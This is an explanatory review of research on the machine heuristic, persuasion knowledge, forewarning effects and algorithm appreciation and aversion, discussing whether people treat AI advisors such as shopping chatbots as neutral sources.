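# The machine heuristic and the perceived neutrality of AI advisors

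## How people judge advisers and resist persuasion

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people assume that something is objective, accurate and free of ideology because a machine produced it. People who reason this way may be less guarded with AI advisors, the AI systems they consult for information, recommendations or judgments. Most people have learned to be wary of advertisers, salespeople and political campaigners, who all want something from them. They may be less wary of a machine that appears to have no motive, in which case it could change their minds more easily than a person making the same argument. Psychologists and marketing researchers studied this wariness for decades before chatbots existed, by looking at how people treat advice from other people.

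### Competence, bias and intent

A shopper choosing between two laptops might hear the same advice from a salesperson, a friend and a chatbot, that he should pay an extra $300 for the one with more memory. He will probably not give all three equal weight. He judges each source on its competence, bias and intent, and these judgments can conflict.

Competence is whether the source knows about laptops. In an example from the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, people take the drug a doctor recommends because they think doctors know about drugs. People also judge competence by manner, and speakers who talk quickly, confidently and plainly seem more expert than hesitant ones. The salesperson probably seems more competent than the friend, and the chatbot may well seem more competent than both.

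Bias is a tendency to favour one answer for reasons unrelated to its merits. A salesperson on commission has an obvious bias, but a friend may also be biased if he bought the expensive model last month and wants to believe he chose well.

Persuasive intent is the aim of changing what someone believes or does. It often accompanies bias, but not always. A friend who recommends a laptop may not care which one the shopper buys. A doctor who presses a patient to give up smoking is trying hard to change his mind, and she is neither biased nor ignorant. Older research on propaganda tended to group these judgments together as trustworthiness. Hovland and Weiss (1951) presented identical messages as coming from trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. They hypothesized that people who suspect a communicator's motives discount the message at first, then come to accept it as they forget who sent it. An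 "untrustworthy" source could be partisan or trying to win converts, and a listener might reasonably treat the two differently.

The chatbot differs from the other advisors because the shopper may believe that it knows a great deal about laptops, gains nothing from the sale and has no stake in what he decides. The last two beliefs together come close to perceived neutrality, which is a user's belief, true or not, that an advisor favours no side and serves no outside interest. This belief may well be false, because a retailer can set up a chatbot to steer customers towards expensive models. The persuasive intent then belongs to the retailer, whether or not software can have aims of its own.

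### The persuasion knowledge model

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) is the standard account of how listeners come to suspect advice. Friestad and Wright argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this persuasion knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. Listeners combine it with what they know about the particular persuader and the topic. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, they rely more on persuasion knowledge when they know little about the topic, as with a new kind of product.

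One can describe the model as a sequence. Suppose a shopper is hesitating over the price of a laptop, and the salesperson mentions that she bought the same one for her daughter.

1. **A cue.** Something about the remark catches his attention. Perhaps it is the timing.
2. **An inference about motive.** He concludes that she may have told him this because she wants the sale.
3. **A changed meaning.** A moment ago the daughter's laptop was evidence about quality. Now it is a sales technique. Friestad and Wright's name for this is the change-of-meaning principle: once people recognise an action as a persuasion tactic, they respond to it differently.
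4. **A coping response.** He asks about the cheaper model, or looks up reviews, or leaves. He might also buy the laptop anyway, having decided that the salesperson is pushy but right.

Coping therefore does not have to mean rejection. In the model, people use persuasion knowledge to pursue their own goals, such as reaching a sound opinion of the product or the seller. Most later research has nevertheless treated this knowledge as a source of scepticism. *Beyond Skepticism*, an article in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, is an exception. In its four studies, drawing on persuasion knowledge could make a persuader more credible. So recognising an attempt to persuade does not guarantee resistance. The model more strongly implies that people cannot cope with an attempt they do not recognise. If the shopper never makes the inference in step 2, he takes the remark about the daughter as simply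 a remark about a laptop.

People often fail to infer an ulterior motive because doing so takes effort. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, tested this with encounters between shoppers and salespeople. They varied how readily an ulterior motive came to mind and how much spare mental capacity the person judging the salesperson had. In the design described in Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, the salesperson flattered the customer either before the purchase, when the motive is easy to see, or after it, when flattery has less obvious use. Participants played either the customer, who was busy with the conversation, or an observer with nothing else to do.

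When the motive was easy to see, customers and observers both used their persuasion knowledge and rated the salesperson lower. When it was harder to see, the busy customers were less likely to use that knowledge, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did. Campbell and Kirmani's explanation is that people form a first impression automatically ("she seems nice") and correct it for possible motives only if they have mental capacity left. Busy customers became more suspicious if material unrelated to shopping had made them think about ulterior motives beforehand. Reminding them about persuasion tactics did not have that effect.

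These results count against the expectation that experience with advertising protects people from new forms of persuasion. The participants were dealing with a salesperson, a very familiar kind of persuader, and the busy ones still missed the motive when it was slightly hidden. Someone using a chatbot to choose a laptop is also busy taking part in a conversation rather than observing it, and has less reason to think about motives. Applying the findings to chatbots is an extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments talked to a machine.

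### Taking intent away, and adding it

Walster and Festinger (1962), in *The Effectiveness of "Overheard" Persuasive Communications*, removed the appearance of intent to persuade without changing the message. Stanford students touring a psychology laboratory tried "blind listening", described to them as a common technique for analysing group behaviour, on what they thought was a live conversation between graduate students in the next room. Half of the groups believed that the graduate students knew about the listeners, and the other half believed that they did not. All the groups heard the same six-minute tape, which called it a "misconception" that smoking causes lung cancer, described invented studies that found no link, and suggested that smoking might even do some good by releasing tension.

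A week later, in an ordinary class, a different experimenter handed out a medical survey that appeared to come from the National Institutes of Health. Four of its questions were about smoking and lung cancer. Students who thought they had been eavesdropping had changed their opinions significantly more than students who thought the speakers knew they were listening.

The speakers were equally expert and took the same side in both versions, but the versions differed in whether the speakers could have been talking for the listeners' benefit. The delay and the separate survey make it unlikely that the students were just humouring the experimenter. The experiment does not carry over directly to AI advisors, because a chatbot addresses its reply to the user, usually in answer to a question, and the user does not overhear it. If a chatbot has the same advantage as an overheard conversation, the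 advantage must come from something else.

In forewarning experiments, researchers tell people about a message's intent or content before they receive it. With a warning of intent, people learn that a speaker will try to change their minds, but not necessarily on what subject. With a warning of topic and position, they learn what the speaker will argue, for instance that the university should make final-year students sit a comprehensive exam, but not necessarily that the speaker aims to persuade them. People who know the position can start assembling arguments against it before the message arrives, whereas those who know only the intent have nothing to argue against yet and can at most resolve to listen critically.

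In two experiments, Petty and Cacioppo (1977) warned people that they would receive a message opposing their views on a topic that mattered to them, and had them write down their thoughts before it arrived. People wrote arguments against the message and for their existing views. Warned participants who had listed their thoughts ended up further from the message's position than people who had received neither a warning nor a message.

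Petty and Cacioppo (1979) then varied how much the topic mattered by telling college students about a new university policy that would take effect either soon or in the distant future. Among students whom the policy would affect, the warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations, a very large effect, though based on only 41 people. Among those it would not affect, the reduction was 0.17 and not statistically significant. In their book *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), Petty and Cacioppo held that a warning of persuasive intent can change both how hard people think about a message and the direction of their thinking. People with no interest in the topic think little about the message, so the warning has little thinking to redirect, and they tend to rely on simple cues such as the source's credibility.

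### The size of the effect

These studies are small and come from one era of psychology, so the pooled figures are more informative than any single study. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which people received a warning, then a message that opposed their views, and then reported their attitudes. The table gives the difference between warned and unwarned people in standard deviations (d). A negative number means that warned people moved less towards the message.

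| Comparison in Wood and Quinn | Studies | d |
|---|---|---|
| All studies in the main analysis | 17 | −0.38 |
| Warning of intent only | 5 | −0.45 |
| Warning of topic and position only | 7 | −0.42 |
| Warning of intent, topic and position | 3 | −0.39 |
| Topic matters to the person | 6 | −0.92 |
| Topic matters little | 6 | −0.01 |
| Distraction between warning and message | 3 | +0.20 (not significant) |

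An average effect of −0.38 is modest. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 65% of warned people end up less persuaded than the average unwarned person, compared with 50% if warnings had no effect. Benoit's (1998) earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies found a correlation of .18, which converts to almost exactly the same size. In Wood and Quinn's main sample, 94% of the effects were in the direction of resistance.

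A warning reduces a message's effect but usually doesn't eliminate it. In seven studies, the researchers could compare warned people with people who had received neither the warning nor the message, and the warned people had still moved towards the message by 0.21.

In Wood and Quinn's larger sample, the effect of warnings varied across conditions, contrary to Benoit's view that they worked about equally well in all of them. In the studies that varied involvement, nearly all of the resistance came from people with something at stake, and distraction eliminated the effect. In three studies on topics that mattered to the participants, such as limits on teenage driving, a delay of a few minutes between warning and message strengthened resistance. These findings fit the idea that people resist by thinking of counterarguments, which requires motive, time and attention. They also suggest that a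 warning will do little for someone idly asking about a subject they have no stake in.

In 20 studies that measured attitudes after a warning but before the message, people had shifted *towards* the position they were about to hear, by 0.37. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting themselves from feeling gullible, since someone who expects to lose an argument can save face by agreeing early. The shift was large when the coming speaker was an expert (0.71) and absent when the speaker was a peer (−0.04), and it nearly disappeared if the experimenter cancelled the message. Studies with expert speakers also tended to use factual topics and to describe the message as highly persuasive, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about assuming that a warning makes people resist immediately, particularly when they think the source knows more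 than they do.

### Reactance

Reactance, the motive to restore a freedom of choice or opinion that seems threatened, is another explanation for resistance besides counterarguing. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. Applied to persuasion, it implies that telling people a message is designed to change their minds provokes them because it encroaches on their freedom to think what they like, and that they push back whatever the topic and however good the arguments. Fukada (1986) found some support for the first claim. People warned of persuasive intent were more concerned about having their opinions manipulated than people who were not warned.

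Reactance does not seem to be the main reason warnings produce resistance. If it were, warnings that mention intent should produce more resistance than warnings that give only the topic and position. In Wood and Quinn's data, the figures are −0.45, −0.42 and −0.39, about as close as one could expect from so few studies. The effect of distraction is also hard to explain by reactance, which requires no thought about the topic.

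This evidence against reactance is decent but not decisive. Wood and Quinn coded the warning in the 1979 experiment as one of topic and position, whereas Petty and Cacioppo described it as a warning of persuasive intent. Each group had three to seven studies, so a few such choices could shift the averages. Two of the three distraction studies warned of topic and position, which makes them weaker evidence about how people respond when they learn only of the intent. Few of the original researchers measured motives directly, so Wood and Quinn had to infer them from the pattern of attitude change.

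More recent evidence suggests that people do at least dislike open attempts to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a description of campaign outreach on a political issue they considered highly important. The campaigner was either a person or an AI chatbot, and the stated purpose was either to inform or to persuade. In both countries, as reactance predicts, people found persuasive outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than informative outreach, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. But the respondents were judging a conversation they had not had, so the experiment does not show how far knowing the intent to persuade would have protected their opinions.

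For AI advisors, it matters less whether counterarguing or reactance contributes more to resistance, because both begin only when people notice that someone is trying to change their minds, or at least that a challenge to their views is coming. Shoppers know that a salesperson is trying to persuade them, but they may not recognise that intent in a chatbot, even if a retailer has set it up to sell. This raises the question of how people respond to a source that seems to have no intent to persuade.

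## The view that machines are seen as objective

People become suspicious of advice when they infer a motive behind it, and they may be slow to infer a motive when the advice comes from a machine. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, developed the most widely used version of this idea. In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) examined how young people decide what to believe online. A claim might pass from a wire report to a newspaper's website, then to a newsgroup, and finally to a friend's e-mail. Few people will check every source in such a chain. Sundar argued that people instead look for quick signs of credibility, many of which the technology itself supplies.

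### From a cue to a judgment

MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four kinds of features that digital media can have. Agency matters most for AI advisors because it concerns who or what appears to be the source of the information.

In Sundar's account, a feature of the interface gives the user a cue that brings to mind a heuristic, a general rule the user already holds. The user applies the rule to judge the content's quality, and from that decides how credible the content is. In one of Sundar's examples, a shopping site invites visitors to chat live with customer service. The invitation is the cue and the rule is that good service means good information, so a visitor may find the site more credible without having checked any of its information.

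The machine heuristic is a rule of thumb people use to judge content. If they think a machine chose a news story, Sundar wrote, they infer that "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". Anything that makes an interface seem machine-like can trigger this inference.

Sundar took three conditions for using a heuristic from earlier research in social psychology. The cue must be available, meaning that the person has noticed it by the time they judge the content. The rule must be accessible, meaning that it comes readily to mind, as frequently used rules do. The rule must also be applicable to the question at hand. Suppose the shopper from the previous section asks a chatbot about laptops. He will rely on the machine heuristic only if he notices that he is dealing with software, tends to think of software as impartial, and is asking something where impartiality matters,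 such as which laptop is better value. Impartiality would hardly matter if he wanted help naming his home network. Sundar therefore predicted that people would trust machines more only when these conditions are met, so a study in which nobody notices the AI label does not refute his prediction.

People can also use a heuristic while thinking hard, for example by deliberately counting a machine's supposed objectivity as one consideration among several. Sundar thought people more often apply such rules unknowingly and can say only that the message seemed credible. This makes the machine heuristic hard to study, since asking people whether they used it may reveal little.

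### The experiment behind the rule

The machine heuristic grew out of an experiment on online news rather than AI. Sundar and Nass (2001), in *Conceptualizing Sources in Online News*, had 48 people read the same six news stories through an online service. They told one group that news editors had selected the stories, another that the computer terminal had, and a third that other users of the service had. A fourth group did a sham selection task and believed they had picked the stories themselves. Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. Sundar later suggested the machine heuristic as the probable reason.

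This is weak evidence, since each group had only about 12 people. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, points out that the computer scored higher than the editors on quality but not on credibility, liking or representativeness. If readers had thought the computer was less biased than the editors, they would probably have rated it as more credible.

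"Other users" did best in the experiment, ahead of the computer. Participants liked the stories more, and thought them better, when other users had supposedly chosen them than when editors or they themselves had. Sundar attributed this to a bandwagon heuristic, by which people assume a story is probably good if others think so. A crowd of readers is not an objective source, so freedom from bias can't be the only thing that raised the ratings. Perhaps the participants had a low opinion of editors. The computer also only picked stories in this experiment, and never wrote or argued anything.

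### Machine, person or helper

Sundar expected human-like interfaces to weaken the machine heuristic. If software has a face, a voice or a personality, users may respond to it as a social being, a tendency he called the social presence heuristic. He thought people might switch between the two heuristics, with the machine heuristic making software more credible in tasks like news selection and social presence making it more credible in emotional matters. His example of social presence was Ramona, an early online chatbot that was very good at getting strangers to trust it and talk about themselves.

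Sundar also suggested that users might see Ramona simply as a helper. Under the helper heuristic, people trust an interface because it seems to be there to help them. He discussed it only briefly, and thought it might work through feelings more than through beliefs about accuracy. He mentioned programs that comfort frustrated computer users, which people generally liked even though the computer running the program had caused the frustration.

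A current conversational assistant gives cues for all three rules. It identifies itself as an AI and produces a neat comparison of laptops in seconds, but it also writes fluently in the first person and asks what else it can do. The machine heuristic would lead a shopper to think that the assistant has no side, while the helper heuristic would lead him to think that it is on his side. The second belief is not strictly one of neutrality, but it would equally discourage him from looking for someone else's motive. If Sundar was right about human-like interfaces, the helper heuristic is the better guess for a chatty assistant and the machine heuristic for something like a price-comparison tool. This is an inference from a model that predates such assistants, and Sundar himself thought that the answer depends on the content.

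In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), 737 Americans read about an algorithm that screened job applicants and systematically gave women lower ratings. Half read that the algorithm was a computational tool, and the rest read that it was like a person on a hiring committee, with its own tastes and opinions. On a scale from 0 to 100, people attributed more prejudice to the human-like algorithm (60) than to the tool (46), as Sundar's prediction implies. But they were no more outraged by it, even though people who saw more prejudice were generally more outraged. Bigman and colleagues suggest that human-likeness offset the difference by also making people more trusting and forgiving.

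A human-like assistant might therefore lose some of its presumed neutrality and gain some goodwill, and it is unclear whether people would be more or less guarded overall. This conclusion is tentative because the participants only read a description, which nearly stated that the algorithm had preferences.

### Machines and motives

The same line of research provides the best evidence that people presume machines are objective. In another experiment, Bigman and colleagues told 230 people about a company that hired almost no women because the initial screener rated them lower than men. The screener was either an algorithm or a human resources specialist. People rated the algorithm's objectivity at 51 out of 100 and the specialist's at 25. They rated the algorithm's prejudice at 54 and the specialist's at 72. They also considered the same conduct somewhat less discriminatory when the algorithm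 was responsible (80 against 89). In a later experiment with only male participants, support for holding the company liable for intentional discrimination was 67 when the screener was human and 49 when it was an algorithm.

Other researchers found much the same and proposed several reasons. *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2021) reports seven studies in which people expected algorithms to discriminate less than humans because they saw algorithms as more accurate and less emotional. People who expected discrimination against themselves became more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) trace the presumption that algorithms discriminate less to a belief that they apply rules blindly, regardless of whom they are evaluating. They found this presumption among members of stigmatised groups as well as in the general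 population. In seven studies with 1,757 participants, Li and colleagues found that people inferred neutral intentions from an AI's decisions and selfish or malicious ones from identical human decisions.

In terms of the persuasion knowledge model, these studies suggest that people are reluctant to infer a bad motive from a machine's behaviour even when they know it was discriminatory. They should be even less likely to look for one in a chatbot that has given them no cause for complaint. This is probably the strongest argument that the machine heuristic makes AI advisors more persuasive. However, it extends findings about prejudice to persuasive intent, which is different because a retailer's chatbot can push an expensive laptop without any ill will towards the shopper.

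Ignorance about AI does not seem to explain why people see machines as objective. Bigman and colleagues found that 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies were less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person, and that the difference was larger among those who said they knew more about AI. The participants rated their own knowledge, so this is weak evidence about the effect of actual expertise.

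The presumption that machines are objective also depends on what they are compared with. A score of 51 for objectivity is middling, and seems good only in comparison with the score of a human who has just discriminated against women. According to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, a press release about a study of public-sector hiring, people tend to view AI more favourably after thinking about the limitations of human decision-makers. Someone alone with a chatbot may have no biased human in mind to compare it with.

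People do not always think algorithms are fairer. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people thought less of risk assessments attributed to an algorithm than of others that were equally accurate and equally biased. This may be consistent with the other results, because people can believe a machine has no bad motives and still object to its making the decision. Bigman and colleagues found signs of both attitudes in a single experiment. Before participants learned of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a person. Learning of the discrimination then increased their outrage less when an algorithm was responsible.

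People also consider who made the machine, at least when someone tells them. In an experiment with 783 participants, Bigman and colleagues varied what people knew about the company that had programmed a discriminatory hiring algorithm. Both measures in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Who discriminated | Prejudice attributed | Moral outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Human HR specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a company known for sexism | 5.05 | 5.83 |
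| Algorithm, no information about its makers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from a company known for equality | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The algorithm from the sexist company had no advantage over the human. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that dislike of the company may have affected the ratings generally. Still, the result suggests that people presume a machine is unbiased only when they are not thinking about those behind it. Their response can also depend on how they think the algorithm works. Sarial-Abi (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, found that members of legally protected groups responded more negatively to algorithms they believed sorted people into social categories the way humans do.

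### Machine-written news

News is closer to persuasion than hiring is, because an article can give a slanted account of a disputed subject. If readers apply the machine heuristic, they should see less bias in an article with a machine's byline than in the same article with a journalist's.

According to Waddell's review, Liu and Wei (2019) found that readers thought news was more objective but less expert when they believed a machine had written it. Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2023) found that an AI byline made coverage of abortion seem less hostile to readers' own side because the source seemed less biased. Other experiments favoured human authors or found no difference, and Graefe and Bohlken's 2020 meta-analysis of 12 experiments found no overall difference in credibility.

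Waddell suspected that readers often overlook the byline, or that many of the articles were too dull to seem biased. In July 2023 he tested both possibilities with 820 Americans, who read a story about the weather or the stock market with the byline "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some versions gave only data, while others added a contentious interpretation, for example that high temperatures were evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies deserved credit for rising markets. Half of the participants were also told in a notice beforehand whether a human or an algorithm had written the story.

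He was right about the bylines, since without the notice no more than 53% of readers could say what kind of author the story had, compared with about 98% of those who saw it. In Sundar's terms, the cue was often unavailable, but making it available did not produce the machine heuristic. Across the whole sample, readers rated the algorithm's stories 3.11 out of 7 for bias and the reporter's 3.22, a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. The result was much the same for the contentious versions. Where the byline did affect ratings, readers found the human somewhat more authentic and trustworthy.

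Readers also tended to reject the heuristic when Waddell put it to them directly. He asked whether a story by an algorithm "must be objective" and "must be free of bias", and average agreement was 2.89 out of 7. Because of the word "must", someone could lean towards trusting machines and still reject both statements. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that machines are unbiased. Waddell thinks attitudes may have changed since 2008.

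The machine heuristic also suggests that people should be more open to an unwelcome argument when it comes from a machine. Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, tested this with articles for and against gender-neutral language in German. Their analysis covered 394 people who already had an opinion on the subject. An AI byline did not make an article more credible to readers who disagreed with it, and it made the article less credible to readers who agreed with it. The byline therefore narrowed the credibility gap between welcome and unwelcome news only by lowering readers' trust in articles that supported their own side.

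### Belief in the heuristic and the effect of the label

One response to these results is that the machine heuristic operates only in people who believe in it. Testing this requires a measure of belief. *Machine Heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) develops one through three studies with 1,129 participants in total. Yang and Sundar first asked 270 people open-ended questions, then used two surveys to find out which answers went together and confirm the pattern. Their seven-item scale measures how strongly a person holds the heuristic. They also identified six groups of words for machines that contribute to the heuristic: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

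Of the words in the scale, only "fair" is plainly about neutrality. "Expert" and "efficient" are about competence, and "superfluous" is not favorable. Yang and Sundar describe the machine heuristic as an assumption that machines perform better, which is broader than Sundar's original rule about ideological bias. Someone could hold this assumption strongly because they think computers are good at arithmetic, without having a particular view about whose interests computers serve. High scores on such a scale are therefore weak evidence of perceived neutrality.

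The main criticism concerns what belief in the heuristic can explain. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a tweet containing an accurate or inaccurate claim, from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic found the source more credible and objective, and less biased. But in the full sample, whether the source was a human or an AI made no significant difference. Jung and colleagues call this the "evanishing effect", in which people recognise the label but it does not systematically change their evaluations.

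The correlation with belief does not support the machine heuristic. Suppose a sample contains trusting people, who agree that machines are objective and give every tweet a 6 for objectivity, whoever posted it, and sceptics, who disagree and give every tweet a 3. Belief in the heuristic would then correlate strongly with perceived objectivity, even though replacing the journalist with a bot would not change any ratings. The correlation would reflect how trusting people are in general, or how readily they agree with survey questions. Causation could also run the other way, if people come to believe in the heuristic because they have found AI reliable.

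Random assignment avoids this problem for the label, because trusting people and sceptics are about equally likely to see the bot label. If the label causes trust, average ratings should differ between the two groups, but they did not differ significantly in this experiment. Only about 115 people saw each label, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Opposite reactions to the label could also have cancelled out. Jung and colleagues did find a difference between the labels among people who believed strongly in the heuristic, but this came from a post hoc analysis, which is more likely than a planned one to turn up a chance difference.

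Better evidence for the heuristic would be a machine label that affects people who believe in it more than people who don't. Sundar and Kim (2019) found this pattern when 160 people made airline reservations with either a machine agent or a human one. People were more willing to reveal their credit card details to the machine. Stronger belief in the heuristic made people more willing to share their details with the machine, but not with the human. If believers were just more trusting in general, they should have been more open with both. However, the belief measured in this experiment was that machines are more secure and trustworthy with personal information. A traveller might trust software with his card number and still suspect it of recommending the airline's more expensive flights.

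Wischnewski and Krämer found a similar pattern for news. Overall, readers rated the AI's article and the journalist's about equally credible, but the AI did better among people who believed more strongly in the heuristic. The regression coefficients imply that the AI's article would be rated more credible than the journalist's above a belief score of about 4.3 out of 7. The average participant scored 3.79. At a score of 6, the AI's advantage would be about 0.4 points on a seven-point credibility scale. They also concluded that people trusted the human author more once the analysis accounted for belief, but the coefficient they relied on is the predicted gap at a belief score of zero, which is below the scale's minimum of 1. For an average participant, the human's advantage was only about 0.1 points.

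These averages may hide a minority who see an AI label as a sign of objectivity. But the researchers did not control who held this belief, and people who hold it may differ from others in their experience with AI or their opinion of journalists. In the German study, participants also reported their belief only after reading the article, so the article could have influenced their answers. Wischnewski and Krämer recommend that future experiments manipulate the belief itself. If some participants first read convincing evidence that machines are objective, and the AI label then raised trust more among them than among the rest, there would be much stronger evidence that the belief was the cause. Higher trust ratings would still not show that people gave an AI's advice more weight when making up their minds.

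## When people prefer algorithmic advice to human advice

Psychologists can measure how much weight people give to advice without asking whether they trust it. In the judge-advisor design, a participant (the "judge") makes an estimate, sees somebody else's estimate as advice, and makes a final estimate. Participants often earn a bonus for accuracy, so they have a reason to use good advice and ignore bad advice. Researchers can keep the advice the same and change only what they tell participants about its source.

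### Weight on advice

The usual measure is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who splits the difference scores 0.5, and someone who adopts the advice outright scores 1.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his true weight. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated this figure from the estimates of people in an earlier study, while the others read that it was the average of those people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average. Participants moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward the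 advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

Suppose a participant first guesses 183 pounds and then receives advice that is 20 pounds lower. If the advice is labeled as coming from an algorithm, he gives it a weight of 0.45 and lowers his guess by 9 pounds, to 174. If it is labeled as coming from a person, he gives it a weight of 0.30 and lowers his guess by 6 pounds, to 177. The label therefore changes his final guess by 3 pounds. If he had first guessed 167 pounds, it would have changed his final guess by less than one pound.

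Logg and colleagues use the term "algorithm appreciation" for people's tendency to give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The difference was moderate (d = 0.42), and individuals in both groups varied widely.

Both groups used the advice too little. People should generally move about halfway toward one random stranger's guess, and further toward an average of several hundred guesses, but in such experiments they typically move only 30–35% of the way. Because people may trust themselves too much, a low weight on an algorithm's advice doesn't by itself show that they distrust algorithms. Researchers have to compare the algorithm with a human advisor to tell.

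### How far algorithm appreciation extends

Logg and colleagues found a similar difference in tasks that seem less suited to calculation. In one, people predicted where songs would rank on the Billboard Hot 100 chart. In another, they read about a woman or a man and predicted how attractive and funny that person would find someone in a photograph, and how much he or she would enjoy a dinner date with them. The advice was always an average of earlier participants' answers.

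| Task | People | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song ranks | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, repeated with students | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Specialists did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues showed the romantic attraction task to 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for researchers on judgment and decision-making, and offered them a bonus for predicting the result accurately. On average, the academics expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. People actually gave the algorithm's advice more weight, by a margin almost as large.

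People also preferred the algorithm when they had to choose. Of 52 students who could see advice on the man's weight from either an algorithm or another participant, 75% chose the algorithm. In another experiment, before estimating how a US state ranked for airline passengers, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own.

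Appreciation was also weaker among experts. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks, including forecasts about Brexit and cyber attacks, to 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. They seem to have been overconfident in their own judgment rather than particularly averse to machines.

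In most of these experiments the human advisors were ordinary people much like the participants. Logg and colleagues accept that people might prefer a human expert to an algorithm. For example, a shopper choosing a laptop may trust software more than a stranger but still prefer to ask a computer technician.

### Algorithm aversion

Four years earlier, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had reported what looks like the opposite result in *Algorithm Aversion*. In one of their five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used information about past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information.

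One group of participants first made 15 forecasts and learned how accurate they were. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants, which paid a dollar for each forecast that came close.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. This was a costly mistake, because people's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the business school task and 90–97% more in a second task about airline passengers. Participants who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them across the five studies saw it do better. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on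 the human. This was also true when the human forecaster was another participant, so people were not just defending their own abilities.

Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for the preference for human forecasters over better algorithms. They argue that it arises partly because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In their largest study, with 1,036 people, average confidence in the model was 3.75 out of 5 in the control group and 3.34 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

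Some of this loss of confidence was justified. The control group in that study expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. After seeing the model's performance, people lowered their estimate for it to about 15. That estimate was more realistic, but it was no reason to bet on a human, because people were less accurate than the model.

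The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues studied people who knew nothing about the algorithm's record, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had watched the algorithm make errors. Dietvorst's participants who had not watched it either preferred the algorithm or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues make this point themselves, and complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof that people generally trust humans more than computers.

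The studies also differed in what they compared the algorithm with. In four of their five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between the model's judgment and their own, which people tend to overrate. Logg and colleagues usually compared the algorithm with other people. Together the results suggest that people start with high, sometimes unrealistically high, expectations of an algorithm's accuracy and then judge its mistakes harshly.

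### What the meta-analyses found

Each of these papers used a few tasks, and by 2025 there were enough experiments for several large meta-analyses. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies and proposed that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise.

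MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or guessing the period of a painting. They are reluctant to rely on it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even though it may do these at least as well as a person, because they want someone to consider their particular case. Logg and colleagues' romantic attraction task fits this pattern, even though participants favored algorithmic advice, because they were predicting a stranger's tastes and not getting advice on their own dating.

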